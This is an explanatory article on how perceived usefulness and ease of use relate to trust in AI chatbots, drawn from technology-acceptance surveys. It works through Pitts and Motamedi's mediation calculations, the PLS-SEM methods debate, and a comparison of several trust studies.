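# Perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use as mediators of trust in AI chatbots

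## What do perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use and trust mean?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and many banks, shops, universities and government offices run their own. Researchers often use questionnaires to study why some people use chatbots and others avoid them. They ask people whether a chatbot seems useful, whether it seems easy to use, whether they trust it and whether they plan to use it, and then examine how the answers are correlated.

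Some of these studies treat perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use as "mediators" of trust, meaning roughly that the two beliefs are part of a causal chain that includes trust. The studies differ on where trust sits in that chain and on what "trust" means, so the terms need defining before the findings make much sense.

### Davis's technology acceptance model

Usefulness and ease of use come from the technology acceptance model (TAM), which Fred Davis, an information systems researcher, developed in his doctoral thesis at MIT and published in 1989. He was concerned that a firm could spend a lot of money on software that its staff then didn't use. Davis (1985), in *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, proposed an early test in which a firm would show some employees a prototype for a short session, measure how motivated they were to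 use it, and predict from that whether they would. He considered only systems that employees use directly, at their own discretion, to support their work. His evidence was a survey of 100 users in organisations and a laboratory experiment in which 40 business students judged two programs for making business graphics, Pendraw and Chartmaster.

Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, defined perceived usefulness as the degree to which someone thinks a system "would enhance his or her job performance", and perceived ease of use as the degree to which someone thinks that using it "would be free of effort". Both definitions concern what a person believes, so a program can still score well on both when an engineer would judge it slow and clumsy.

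In the model, external features of the system, such as its menus or functions, affect how useful and how easy to use it seems. These two beliefs affect a person's intention to use the system, and intention leads to use. The features affect behaviour only through these beliefs, so a better menu makes no difference if nobody notices it. Davis took this idea from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, who held that outside circumstances influence people's intentions only through what they believe and how they weigh those beliefs.

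In the model, perceived ease of use also affects perceived usefulness. Davis argued in his thesis that operating software is part of a person's job, so if that part takes less effort, the person gets more done overall. Other things being equal, an easier program is therefore more useful. The model has no effect in the other direction, because a program that greatly improves a quarterly report isn't any easier to operate as a result. Davis also thought that people form the two beliefs in different ways. Someone who has tried a program for half an hour has experienced how easy it is to use, but is still mostly guessing how useful it will be on the job.

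The thesis version of the model used a general attitude towards the system where later versions use intention. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) measured both in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* and found that attitude mediated only part of the effect of the two beliefs on intention. The settled version, which chatbot researchers usually borrow, drops attitude. In it, features affect the two beliefs, the beliefs affect intention, and intention affects use.

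In the 1989 article, which covered 152 users and four office programs, both beliefs correlated with use, usefulness more strongly than ease. The correlation between ease of use and current use was 0.45 in one study, and the correlation between ease of use and future use was 0.59 in the other, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Davis's further analysis suggested that ease might matter mainly because it makes a program seem more useful. His study with Bagozzi and Warshaw followed 107 users for 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness accounted for more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use the software, and the small effect of ease had faded.

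The same study suggests that intention can be a weak predictor of later use. The plans users stated after a one-hour introduction had a correlation of only 0.35 with how much they used the system 14 weeks later, so they explained about 12% of the variation in use. Plans stated at the end of the period had a higher correlation, 0.63, but by then users had months of experience to base them on. Many chatbot surveys measure intention but not use.

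### From belief to score

Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they treat usefulness, ease of use, trust and intention as constructs, which they infer from a person's answers to several related statements, or "items". Davis's six items for usefulness included whether the system would help people finish tasks more quickly and whether it would raise their productivity. Another, "Using the system would make it easier to do my job", also measures usefulness, despite the word "easier", because it concerns the job rather than the program. His ease-of-use items concern learning to operate the program, getting it to do what one wants and becoming skilful with it.

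Chatbot researchers reword these statements for their own setting. Pitts and Motamedi (2026), in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, put four items for each construct to undergraduates at a large public university in the United States and analysed 229 sets of answers. These are examples, with the students' average answer to each:

| Construct | One of the four items | Average (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
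| Perceived usefulness | "An AI chatbot would be a useful tool to have while learning." | 3.82 |
| Perceived ease of use | "I find AI chatbots easy to communicate with." | 3.73 |
| Trust | "I could rely on an AI chatbot for assistance while I am learning." | 3.45 |
| Intention | "I plan to use an AI chatbot while learning in the future." | 3.73 |

A student answers each item on a scale from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". The simplest score for a construct is the average, so a student who marks the four trust items 4, 4, 3 and 3 gets a trust score of 3.5. Pitts and Motamedi used software that took a weighted average instead, with weights estimated from the data. With either method, using several items reduces the effect of a student misreading one of them. The scores are useful for comparison, such as testing whether students who score higher on usefulness also score higher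 on trust. A score means little by itself, and 3.5 out of 5 does not mean "70% trust".

The rewording can change what a construct covers. Davis defined usefulness in terms of job performance, and the obvious equivalent for a student would be marks or learning. The four usefulness items in the student survey cover whether a chatbot would be useful, reduce frustration and provide valuable academic support, but none covers marks or learning. Pitts and Motamedi point out that "help" can mean a clearer explanation to one student and a finished assignment to another, and that their items cannot distinguish between the two.

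Many chatbot studies call perceived usefulness "performance expectancy" and perceived ease of use "effort expectancy". These terms come from the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) built from eight competing models, including TAM, in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*. They merged five nearly identical constructs, including perceived usefulness, into performance expectancy, the belief that using a system will help a person make gains in job performance. They also merged perceived ease of use with two similar constructs into effort expectancy, the degree of ease associated with using the system. UTAUT adds two constructs that TAM lacked, social influence (whether people who matter to the user think he or she should use the system) and facilitating conditions (whether the organisation and its equipment support its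 use). For most purposes, findings about performance expectancy and effort expectancy also apply to perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, respectively.

### Trust, willingness to depend, and reliance

Neither TAM nor UTAUT included trust as a core construct. Researchers added it when they applied these models to settings where users can lose something by depending on the wrong party, such as online shopping, an early example. Trust is the hardest of the three terms to define because in everyday speech the word can mean a belief, a readiness to act on that belief, or sometimes the act itself.

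Researchers commonly divide trust between people into beliefs about ability, honesty and goodwill. A traveller whose airline chatbot tells her she can cancel a ticket for a refund may believe that it has the right rules and applies them correctly to her fare (ability), that it states those rules truthfully and in full (honesty), and that the airline set it up to help passengers rather than to avoid paying refunds (goodwill). Whether a program can be honest or mean well is debatable, so some researchers use more neutral terms for technology. Pitts and Motamedi list functionality (the system works), reliability (it behaves consistently) and helpfulness (it gives adequate assistance), which match ability, honesty and goodwill fairly well.

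Willingness to depend on a chatbot goes beyond believing that it is competent, honest and well-meant. A traveller who believes all this might rely on its answer when buying a £30 ticket but not a £900 one, because she has more to lose. Definitions of trust as willingness to depend therefore mention risk. Pitts and Motamedi, for example, adopt a definition of students' trust as a willingness to rely on an AI system's guidance "under conditions of uncertainty and potential vulnerability".

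Reliance is what she then does. If she cancels the ticket because of the chatbot's answer, she has relied on it, regardless of how much trust she would report on a questionnaire. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. She might have serious doubts but cancel anyway because it is two in the morning and the telephone line is closed, or she might trust the chatbot completely but never act on the answer because her plans change. According to Pitts and Motamedi, a student who is unsure of a chatbot's feedback can similarly rely on it, give up on the tool, or keep using it while checking its output. Researchers can tell which of these the student chose only from a record of behaviour.

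Which of these meanings a survey measures depends on its items more than on the word "trust" in a title. Pitts and Motamedi discuss trust both as a willingness and as a set of beliefs, but their four items are about whether the student could depend on a chatbot for assistance, rely on it, count on it or trust it. No item mentions honesty or whose interests the chatbot serves. The answers probably come closest to measuring willingness to depend, although "I could depend on it" can also express a belief that the chatbot is dependable. None of the items measures actual reliance, even though one uses the word "rely". The students do seem to have drawn some distinction between trust and usefulness. Average answers ranged from 3.28 to 3.48 for the trust items and from 3.46 to 3.82 for the usefulness items, and the item containing the word "trust" had the lowest average of the eight.

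### Mediators and moderators

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Suppose a bank replaces a chatbot that responds only to set keywords with one that takes questions in plain sentences. Customers find the new one easier to use, so more of them plan to use it again. Perceived ease of use then mediates the effect of the redesign on customers' intention to use the chatbot again. The mediation is complete if the redesign increases that intention only by making the chatbot seem easier to use, and partial if it also does so in another way, perhaps because the new chatbot can handle more kinds of request.

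A moderator changes how strongly one thing affects another, and it need not be part of the chain between them. Experience might be a moderator among the bank's customers. Ease could decide whether a newcomer intends to use the chatbot, while a customer who has used it every week for a year may agree that the new version is easier but care only whether it solves the problem. The link between ease and intention would then be strong for newcomers and weak for experienced customers. Venkatesh and colleagues found a similar pattern with workplace software, where effort affected people's intentions just after training but stopped mattering as they kept using the system. The other moderators in their theory were gender, age and whether use was voluntary.

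If perceived ease of use is a mediator, the redesign changes how easy the chatbot seems, and that in turn changes whether people intend to use it. A correlation between ease and intention is not enough to show this, because customers who already liked the bank might rate everything about its chatbot highly. Ease and intention would then rise and fall together without either causing the other.

### Three claims in one phrase

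In studies of chatbots, "mediators of trust" can mean at least three things, which differ in where trust comes in the causal chain.

Trust can be the outcome. Something about the chatbot makes it seem more useful and easier to use, and people trust it more as a result. At the bank, customers can ask questions in plain sentences, which makes the chatbot feel easy to use and leads them to trust it. This is the most literal sense of "mediators of trust", since usefulness and ease carry an effect to trust, and it doesn't require intention to use the chatbot to be part of the model.

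Trust can also be the starting point, with intention to use as the outcome. In Pitts and Motamedi's model, people who trust a chatbot find it more useful and easier to use, and therefore plan to use it. Their reasoning is that a student who is confident in the answers skips much of the work of checking them and gets more out of each one. Usefulness and ease of use are still the mediators, but here they mediate the effect of trust on intention.

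Alternatively, trust can be the mediator. People find a chatbot useful and easy to use, so they come to trust it, and that trust makes them plan to use it. "Mediators of trust" is then the wrong description, but these studies involve the same constructs and arguments, so it is easy to group them with studies in which usefulness and ease of use are the mediators.

The differences matter to anyone who wants to act on the findings. If trust is the outcome, the bank can raise it by making the chatbot easier to use. If trust is the starting point, the same redesign may bring in users without raising trust, and the bank would have to raise it another way, such as by making the chatbot's answers more accurate. If trust is the mediator, usefulness and ease of use will bring in users only to the extent that they first raise trust.

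Studies often blur these claims, partly because one diagram can include several of them. In Pitts and Motamedi's model, the opinions of students' friends and other people who matter to them affect trust, which in turn affects usefulness and ease and may also affect intention directly. More than one claim may also be true of the same person. A student might try a chatbot because it is easy, come to trust it after a few good answers, find it more useful as they rely on it more, and then trust it more again. Someone who fills in a questionnaire partway through that process would rate everything highly, and the researcher decides what causes what, usually before looking at the data.

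## How is a mediated effect calculated from survey answers?

Researchers first decide which constructs to connect with arrows. Software turns the survey answers into a score for each construct, and the researchers check that the scores are reliable and measure different things. The software then estimates a path coefficient for each arrow, and multiplying the coefficients along a route gives the mediated effect. The student survey by Pitts and Motamedi is a good example because they published enough figures for a reader to redo most of the calculations.

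The survey ran online in autumn 2024. Of the 293 students who responded, 229 gave answers complete enough to analyse. Their average age was 20, about 90% had used a chatbot before, and 63% used one daily or weekly, so most were experienced users. Besides trust, usefulness, ease of use and intention, the questionnaire covered enjoyment (whether a chatbot makes learning more interesting or pleasant) and subjective norms (whether people who matter to the student would think he or she should use one).

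The model has 14 arrows. Subjective norms affect all five other constructs. Trust and enjoyment each affect ease of use, usefulness and intention. Ease of use affects usefulness and intention, and usefulness affects intention.

### Scores and reliability

A construct's score is only worth using if its items agree with each other, meaning that students who mark one of them high tend to mark the others high too. The usual measure of agreement is Cronbach's alpha. For K items with an average correlation of r between them, it is roughly

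α = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

Four items with an average correlation of 0.74 have an alpha of 0.92, the alpha for trust in this survey. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, and the alphas for the six constructs ranged from 0.846 for ease of use to 0.947 for intention. Researchers also check each item's "loading", which in this kind of analysis is its correlation with the score for its own construct. All but one of the 24 loadings were above 0.70. The exception, at 0.691, was an ease-of-use item about whether the student would easily understand a chatbot.

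A high alpha is limited evidence that the four items measure trust, because the items are close to synonyms and would have a high alpha whatever they measured.

### Discriminant validity

Usefulness can mediate the effect of trust only if the two are distinct. Evidence that two sets of survey items measure different things is called discriminant validity, and researchers check for it with an older and a newer method.

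The older check, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, uses the average share of the variation in a construct's items that the construct explains. The square root of that share should be larger than the construct's correlation with any other construct. Trust and usefulness pass, with square roots of 0.900 and 0.884 and a correlation of 0.827. But Jörg Henseler, Christian Ringle and Marko Sarstedt found in simulations that the older checks often miss overlapping constructs, and proposed a replacement in *A new criterion for assessing discriminant validity in variance-based structural equation modeling* (2015).

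The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) divides the average correlation between items from different constructs by the typical correlation between items from the same construct. A ratio of 1 would mean that trust items correlate as strongly with usefulness items as with each other. Many researchers worry when the ratio exceeds 0.85, and nearly all do when it exceeds 0.90.

Pitts and Motamedi used the older check in the first version of their paper and added HTMT in the revised one, where the ratio for trust and usefulness is 0.904. Their reliability figures imply that two items from the same construct correlate at about 0.73, and a trust item and a usefulness item at about 0.66. The students barely distinguished between the two constructs. Some of the estimated effect of trust on usefulness may therefore come from measuring the same opinion twice, perhaps because the items are worded so similarly.

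### The mediation equations

The simplest mediation model has a starting point X, a mediator M and an outcome Y. In this survey they could be trust, usefulness and intention. The model consists of two regression equations:

M = aX + e

Y = c′X + bM + e

The coefficient *a* is how much the mediator, M, changes with X, and *b* is how much the outcome changes with M among people with the same X. The direct effect, *c′*, is how much the outcome changes with X among people with the same M. Each *e* is the part its equation leaves unexplained.

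Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (c′ + ab)X plus the unexplained parts. The indirect effect is therefore *ab*, and the total effect is *c′* + *ab*.

In the student survey, *a* is 0.428 and *b* is 0.385. These path coefficients are in standard deviations, and for both trust and intention a standard deviation is about one point on the five-point scale. A student whose trust is one point higher would be expected to find chatbots more useful, and so to score about 0.165 points higher on intention.

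The full model works in the same way but has more terms. The equation for intention has five predictors, and each coefficient compares students who are alike on the other four. A route with two mediators has three paths to multiply. Trust reaches intention by three indirect routes:

| Route from trust to intention | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through usefulness | 0.428 × 0.385 | 0.165 |
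| Through ease of use | 0.354 × 0.142 | 0.050 |
| Through ease of use, then usefulness | 0.354 × 0.301 × 0.385 | 0.041 |
| All three routes | | 0.256 |

The sum matches the total indirect effect that Pitts and Motamedi report. Adding the direct path from trust to intention, 0.077, gives a total effect of 0.333. About three quarters of the estimated effect of trust is therefore indirect, and the route through usefulness alone makes up about half of it.

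These results depend heavily on which arrows the model includes. The plain correlation between trust and intention is 0.715, more than twice the total effect, and in the model the difference comes from subjective norms and enjoyment. Trust and enjoyment correlate at 0.716, but the model has no arrow between them. Pitts and Motamedi could reasonably have drawn one from trust to enjoyment, since people may enjoy a tool more when they don't have to doubt it. Their published correlations imply that the indirect effect of trust would then have been about 0.50, twice as large, from the same survey answers.

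Subjective norms have the largest total indirect effect in the study, which is also a result of how the model's arrows are drawn. No other variable comes before subjective norms in the model, so the calculation treats their whole association with intention as an effect. Their direct and indirect effects add up to 0.576, almost the same as their plain correlation with intention, 0.577.

### Bootstrapped intervals

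A different group of 229 students would have given somewhat different answers, so the estimates need a margin of error. A textbook formula gives this margin for a single path. But an indirect effect is a product of paths, and products of uncertain numbers tend to have lopsided distributions that the formula doesn't fit, so researchers use bootstrapping instead.

The software draws 229 students at random from the original 229, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some students appear more than once and others don't appear at all. It then recalculates every path and every product. Pitts and Motamedi repeated this 5,000 times. The 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the 5,000 results. If it excludes zero, researchers call the effect statistically significant.

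The total indirect effect of trust was significant, but Pitts and Motamedi report no test of the three separate routes. The route through usefulness is probably safe, since both of its paths have p-values below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero, and the usual cut-off is 0.05.)

The mediated effect through ease of use alone is doubtful because the path from ease of use to intention has a p-value of 0.069. The 95% interval for that path is roughly −0.01 to 0.30, so the mediated effect, listed as 0.050 in the table, could easily be zero or twice as large. The route through ease of use and then usefulness doesn't include this path, but its effect is small.

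### Full and partial mediation

Mediation is full (or complete) if the direct path, *c′*, is zero and partial if it isn't. Researchers commonly test the direct path and declare full mediation if it isn't significant. In the student survey, the direct path is 0.077 (*p* = 0.288), so by this rule usefulness and ease of use would fully mediate the effect of trust on intention.

The rule is poor because a non-significant result doesn't mean the effect is zero. The p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.22 for the direct path. At the upper end, the direct effect would be nearly as large as the whole indirect effect. The survey is too small to distinguish no direct effect from a substantial one.

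The classification also depends on sample size. Standard errors shrink as samples grow, so with about 800 students the same estimate of 0.077 would have been significant. The result would then have been classified as partial mediation, even if the students' opinions were no different.

Even a direct effect of exactly zero would be hard to interpret, because the direct path includes every route the researchers didn't measure, and some of these can cancel out. Trust might make one student keener to use a chatbot because she worries less about embarrassing mistakes, and make another less keen because he thinks he would rely on it too much. Reporting the sizes of the indirect and direct effects with their intervals is safer than picking a label such as "full mediation". Pitts and Motamedi are fairly careful, writing that trust may contribute "primarily" by affecting how students evaluate the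 chatbot's help.

### How much usefulness adds

Pitts and Motamedi call usefulness the strongest predictor of intention. Its path coefficient of 0.385 is the largest of the five leading to intention, but two other statistics make its effect look weaker.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how far the other predictors duplicate a given one. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in that predictor that the others account for. A VIF of 1 means no duplication, and a common rule of thumb treats values above 5 as a concern. Usefulness has a VIF of 5.201, so the other four predictors account for about 81% of its variation. The standard error of its path is about 2.3 times what it would be if usefulness were unrelated to the others. Few students rate usefulness high and everything else low, so the data provide little information for separating the effect of usefulness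 from the rest.

The other statistic, f², measures how much worse the prediction would be without a given predictor. It is the drop in R² after removing the predictor, divided by the share of variation that the full model leaves unexplained. By convention, 0.02 is small, 0.15 medium and 0.35 large. Usefulness has an f² of 0.108. The five predictors together account for 70.2% of the variation in intention, and the other four alone would account for about 67%.

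Usefulness is strongly related to intention, but trust, ease of use, enjoyment and subjective norms can also predict most of the variation in intention that it predicts. Among the students' beliefs about chatbots, enjoyment has a larger total effect than usefulness. Its direct path is 0.247 and its indirect effects through ease of use and usefulness add about 0.16, for a total of about 0.41.

### PLS-SEM and its critics

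Structural equation modelling (SEM) estimates a network of paths between constructs. Pitts and Motamedi used one of its two main forms, partial least squares SEM (PLS-SEM), as do most chatbot surveys. The software repeatedly adjusts the weights of the items until they barely change, then uses them to calculate a score for each construct. It then runs ordinary regressions on the scores.

Covariance-based SEM treats a construct, such as a student's trust, as a hidden cause of her four answers, each of which also contains some random error. The software finds the paths and loadings that best reproduce the covariances among all the items. This separates the construct from the errors, whereas PLS-SEM scores include the errors because they are sums of answers. Covariance-based SEM also tests whether the model as a whole fits the data.

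It is hard to say what PLS-SEM maximises. It does not maximise R², the explained variation in the outcome, although a leading textbook used to say it did. Rönkkö, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Marketing or methodology?*, showed this by finding other weights that gave a higher R². In a customer survey, PLS-SEM had an R² of 0.462 for loyalty, while canonical correlation analysis had 0.514.

Hair, Sarstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Going beyond the untold facts in PLS–SEM and moving forward*, concede that some of their own earlier writing was inaccurate on this point. They explain that PLS-SEM reduces unexplained variation one step at a time and has no single overall target, as its inventor, Herman Wold, intended. They also object that the rival weights make no sense, because under them a company would have a worse image if customers saw it as innovative.

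Rönkkö and colleagues also question whether the weights are useful. In three public data sets, one of them a technology acceptance survey, they compared the weighted scores with plain sums of the answers. The two scores correlated at 0.99 or higher for every construct but one, which included an item that fit poorly with the others. In their view, PLS-SEM is usually ordinary regression with more complicated reporting. According to *Partial Least Squares Path Modeling* (2016), the editors of one journal had warned that they would probably reject papers using the method without sending them for review.

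The most serious objection to PLS-SEM concerns random error in the scores. Henseler, who had answered earlier criticism of the method in *Common Beliefs and Reality About PLS* (2014), raised this objection with Schuberth and other colleagues in *Why researchers should be cautious about using PLS-SEM* (2025). They constructed data on 100 imaginary buyers in which trust had an effect of 0.81 on the intention to buy again and a marketing tactic had an effect of 0.15. When they measured trust with two imperfect items, PLS-SEM underestimated its effect by 38% and gave the tactic a negative effect, and the standard reliability checks did not detect the problem.

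Guenther, Guenther and colleagues, in *PLS-SEM and reflective constructs*, replied that the differences between PLS-SEM and covariance-based SEM shrink as the number of items and the sample size grow. They argue that with four or more items and loadings above 0.70, the two methods give practically the same path estimates. They also doubt that constructs are hidden causes. People may form an attitude only when asked about it, from whatever comes to mind, in which case covariance-based SEM has no hidden quantity to recover. In simulations they cite, covariance-based SEM did worse when its assumptions were wrong than PLS-SEM did when its own were wrong. Ringle, a co-author, declares a financial interest in SmartPLS, the program that Pitts and Motamedi used.

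The disagreement affects how to read the HTMT ratio of 0.904. If trust and usefulness are hidden causes of the answers, the ratio estimates their correlation, corrected for random error in the answers, and the plain correlation of 0.827 is too low. If they are only weighted sums of answers, their correlation is 0.827. Henseler and colleagues give an example where two such sums had a correlation of 0.70 and an HTMT of 0.93.

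The choice of method probably matters for Pitts and Motamedi's results, because their predictors overlap so much that small errors in the scores have large effects on the estimates. They have four items per construct and mostly high loadings, but those conditions may not be enough to make the choice hardly matter, as the defenders' standard implies. Using the published alphas to correct the published correlations for random error raises the path from usefulness to intention from 0.385 to roughly 0.7 and makes the direct path from trust slightly negative. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and the margin of error would be wide. Usefulness remains the main route from trust to intention either way, but the estimated size of that route depends heavily on the method.

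A proper version of the correction is easy to run in SmartPLS 4 with a variant called consistent PLS-SEM, and Cheah, Sarstedt and colleagues (2026) explain how. Guenther and colleagues themselves recommend estimating a model with both kinds of SEM and checking whether the conclusions agree. Pitts and Motamedi offer their anonymised data on request, so other researchers could make that comparison.

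## Do people trust chatbots because they find them useful and easy to use?

Pitts and Motamedi use trust as a predictor in their model, but many other researchers treat it as the outcome and estimate how much more people trust a chatbot if they find it useful and easy to use. In the studies that measured usefulness, people who found a chatbot or other AI system more useful generally trusted it more. The results for ease of use are less consistent, and the coefficients for both beliefs depend heavily on the other variables in the model.

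### Why usefulness and ease might lead to trust

Jiang, Liang and Chen (2026), in *The association between generative AI acceptance and college students' career preparation*, argue that ordinary users cannot gain confidence in generative AI by understanding its inner workings. Users can still judge a chatbot by what it does for them. A student who gets real help with essays and searches has some evidence of its ability, and so more reason to trust its next answer.

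Two of the four students interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) described learning from results in this way. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, trusts ChatGPT to debug his code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Ishaan, a postgraduate, began by trusting it to gather information. Then he looked up some of the references it gave him, found that they didn't exist, and decided he couldn't trust it for more complex work.

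A chatbot's good results are mainly evidence of its ability. If a bank's chatbot finds a missing payment in seconds, the customer learns that it can search her account, but not whether the bank keeps the conversation private or whether the chatbot would tell her about a cheaper account.

The argument that ease of use builds trust is less direct. A customer who has to rephrase a question three times may start to doubt that the chatbot has understood her, and then that its answer fits her question. Customers may also take a smooth interface as a sign that the bank developed the service carefully and competently. Jiang and colleagues suggest that easy tools put students off less, so students use them more and gradually come to trust them.

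A chatbot's ease of use is poor evidence that its answers are right, so one would expect trust to depend more on usefulness than on ease of use. Ease of use could still have a sizeable effect if, as Davis thought, people find a program more useful because it is easier to use.

### How closely trust follows usefulness

Researchers were testing these ideas before ChatGPT existed. For *Exploring chatbot trust*, Alagarsamy and Mehrolia (2023) surveyed 435 customers who had used the chatbots of four large Indian banks. The survey ran from March 2020 to April 2021, when such chatbots could answer only questions their programmers had anticipated. Nearly half of the customers used one about once a month.

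The model included 12 possible influences on trust, which together explained 38.6% of its variation. Usefulness had a path coefficient of 0.143 and ease of use 0.129, both statistically significant. The largest coefficient was −0.174, for perceived risk, meaning that customers who saw more risk in using the chatbot trusted it less. Service quality and a general disposition to trust had coefficients of about the same size as usefulness. (The article gives two different figures for service quality, but its figures for usefulness and ease are consistent throughout.)

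The coefficients for usefulness and ease of use are small. Based on the published figures, removing either one from the model would lower the explained variation by only about one percentage point. Each would have an f² just under 0.02, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

This understates how closely usefulness and trust go together, because several of the other predictors overlap with usefulness. A customer who gets quick, accurate answers will probably call the chatbot useful for that reason. The model compares customers who rate information quality, service quality and enjoyment the same but usefulness differently, so the comparison leaves out much of what makes a chatbot useful. The correlation between usefulness and trust, without adjusting for the other predictors, was 0.422.

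The coefficient for usefulness was about four times as large among early users of ChatGPT. Choudhury and Shamszare (2024), in *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust*, surveyed 607 American adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month, in February and March 2023. Performance expectancy, the UTAUT term for usefulness, had a coefficient of 0.598 (95% interval 0.522 to 0.672). The coefficients for satisfaction (0.165) and the belief that the benefits outweigh the risks (0.114) were much smaller. The model explained 64.6% of the variation in trust.

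Part of the difference from the bank survey comes from the shorter list of competing predictors, and part probably comes from how trust was measured. Choudhury and Shamszare used seven items, covering competence, reliability, transparency, credibility, harmlessness, honesty and privacy. Someone who agrees with the usefulness item that ChatGPT "helps me make informed and timely decisions" could hardly deny the trust item that it is "competent in providing the information and guidance I need". Honesty and privacy are less obviously connected to usefulness. Yet all seven trust items averaged between 3.10 and 3.27 on a four-point scale, and the highest average was for privacy, which an ordinary user has almost no way of checking. Many respondents may have had a favourable impression of ChatGPT and agreed with any positive statement about it.

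Usefulness also had a large coefficient in the most recent of these surveys, which Jiang and colleagues conducted in February 2026 with 539 undergraduates in China, two thirds of them in Guangdong Province. Among students who gave the same rating for ease of use, those who rated the usefulness of generative AI one point higher on a five-point scale had trust scores about half a point higher (0.514). The corresponding figure for ease of use was 0.172. The standardized coefficients are roughly 0.49 for usefulness and 0.18 for ease of use.

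The trust scale in this survey is not well suited to this question. Four of its 11 items are about whether AI is capable and works reliably. The other seven are about attitudes towards adopting AI and its expected benefits for work and careers, which are close to usefulness. The scale also covers AI technology in general, while the usefulness items cover generative AI applications. A student could find a chatbot very useful for essays but distrust the AI that screens her job applications, and her trust score would combine the two opinions.

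Researchers disagree about the findings of Mostafa and Kasamani's 2021 study of people's initial trust in chatbots. Alagarsamy and Mehrolia cite it as evidence that both usefulness and ease of use predict trust, but Choudhury and Shamszare say it found no significant effect of performance expectancy.

### Where ease of use matters, and where it doesn't

Jiang and colleagues suggest that ease had the smaller coefficient in their survey because people use generative AI by writing ordinary sentences. Nearly all students should therefore find it easy, which would leave little variation in ease to explain differences in trust. Their data don't support this explanation, since the students' ratings for ease varied slightly more than their ratings for usefulness, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.57.

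Among the American ChatGPT users, effort had no clear direct effect on trust. Choudhury and Shamszare measured perceived workload, which they treat as similar to effort expectancy, and its coefficient for trust was −0.047, with an interval from −0.102 to 0.007. Workload had a small effect on satisfaction (−0.142), which in turn affected trust, but multiplying the two paths gives an indirect effect of only −0.023. Choudhury and Shamszare still conclude that reducing users' workload is vital for satisfaction and so for trust, although workload explained 2% of the variation in satisfaction.

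Workload is also a questionable measure of ease of use. The workload scale had two items, "Using ChatGPT was mentally demanding" and "I had to work hard to use ChatGPT". On average, people agreed with the first (3.21 out of 4) and disagreed with the second (2.20). Someone who uses ChatGPT to understand a difficult contract may find the session demanding because of the contract, even if ChatGPT is easy to use. One of the performance items was also about ChatGPT reducing the user's workload, so the coefficient for performance expectancy may already include some of the benefit of saving effort.

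Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science. They asked directly about ease of use and measured trust with a single overall rating of ChatGPT. They didn't measure usefulness, but they did measure perceived expertise, which is the closest to it of the seven qualities in their model. Perceived expertise had the largest coefficient, at 0.34. Ethical risk, scored so that a higher number meant fewer ethical worries, was second at 0.19. The coefficient for ease of use was 0.12 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.311).

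This result alone can neither support nor rule out the "secondary" effect of ease described in their abstract. The p-value implies an interval from about −0.11 to 0.35, so the true coefficient for ease could be zero or as large as the estimate for expertise. Ease alone correlated moderately with trust (0.437). But students who found ChatGPT easy to use also tended to find it transparent and less risky, and a survey of 115 people is too small to separate the effects of these opinions on trust.

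Ease of use also did not predict trust in research on health chatbots. Viswanath Prakash and Das (2020), in *Would you Trust a Bot for Healthcare Advice?*, found four predictors of consumers' trust: usefulness, safety risk, a general propensity to trust, and "social presence", the feeling of dealing with a person. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, report that ease of use did not affect trust in what appears to be the same research, though they credit it to Prakash and Gupta.

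The clearest exception is *How physicians embrace AI* (Cicin and Gürkan, 2026), a survey of 414 physicians in Türkiye conducted between June and September 2023. Ease of use had the largest coefficient for trust (0.277), followed by the views of colleagues and other people who matter to the physician (0.237). Usefulness had a coefficient of 0.171. The survey covered medical AI in general, which includes programs that read scans or flag abnormal test results, and the questionnaire didn't define AI. The results may therefore be weak evidence about chatbots.

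Cicin and Gürkan suggest that easy technology makes a good impression when physicians first use it. But 71% of the physicians said their institutions did not use AI, so many were presumably rating how easy they expected it to be. A physician who is comfortable with computers might expect medical AI to be both easy to use and trustworthy. The ease ratings did correlate with perceived behavioural control (0.521), which is roughly whether physicians feel they have the ability and means to use AI.

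In a second analysis, Cicin and Gürkan combined usefulness and ease of use into one factor, and its effect on trust was no longer significant (0.186, *p* = 0.160). They infer that physicians who see AI as useful and easy to use may decide to use it without first coming to trust it. A simpler explanation is that the combined factor was a poor measure. Usefulness and ease of use correlated at only 0.381, and the factor's alpha was 0.552, well below the usual minimum of 0.70. The confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.07 to 0.45, too wide to show that the effect disappeared.

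Experience might explain some of the disagreement about ease, since Venkatesh and colleagues found that the effect of ease on people's intentions to use a system faded with practice. If trust works the same way, ease should matter most to people who have barely used a system, such as many of the Turkish physicians, and least to regular users of ChatGPT. The results fit this pattern, but the surveys also differ in country, profession, type of AI and wording. A much better test would be to estimate the coefficient for ease separately for new and experienced users of one chatbot.

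### How large the effects are

The table gives the published coefficients in standard deviations, except for those of Bouyzourn and Birch, which are in points on a five-point scale. The figures for Jiang and colleagues were converted from scale points, and the explained variation for the physicians was calculated from the published coefficients and correlations.

| Survey | Respondents | Type of AI | Usefulness to trust | Ease to trust | Variation in trust explained by the full model |
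|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alagarsamy and Mehrolia | 435 bank customers, India, 2020–21 | Bank chatbots | 0.143 | 0.129 | 38.6% |
| Choudhury and Shamszare | 607 adults, United States, early 2023 | ChatGPT | 0.598 | −0.047 for workload (not significant) | 64.6% |
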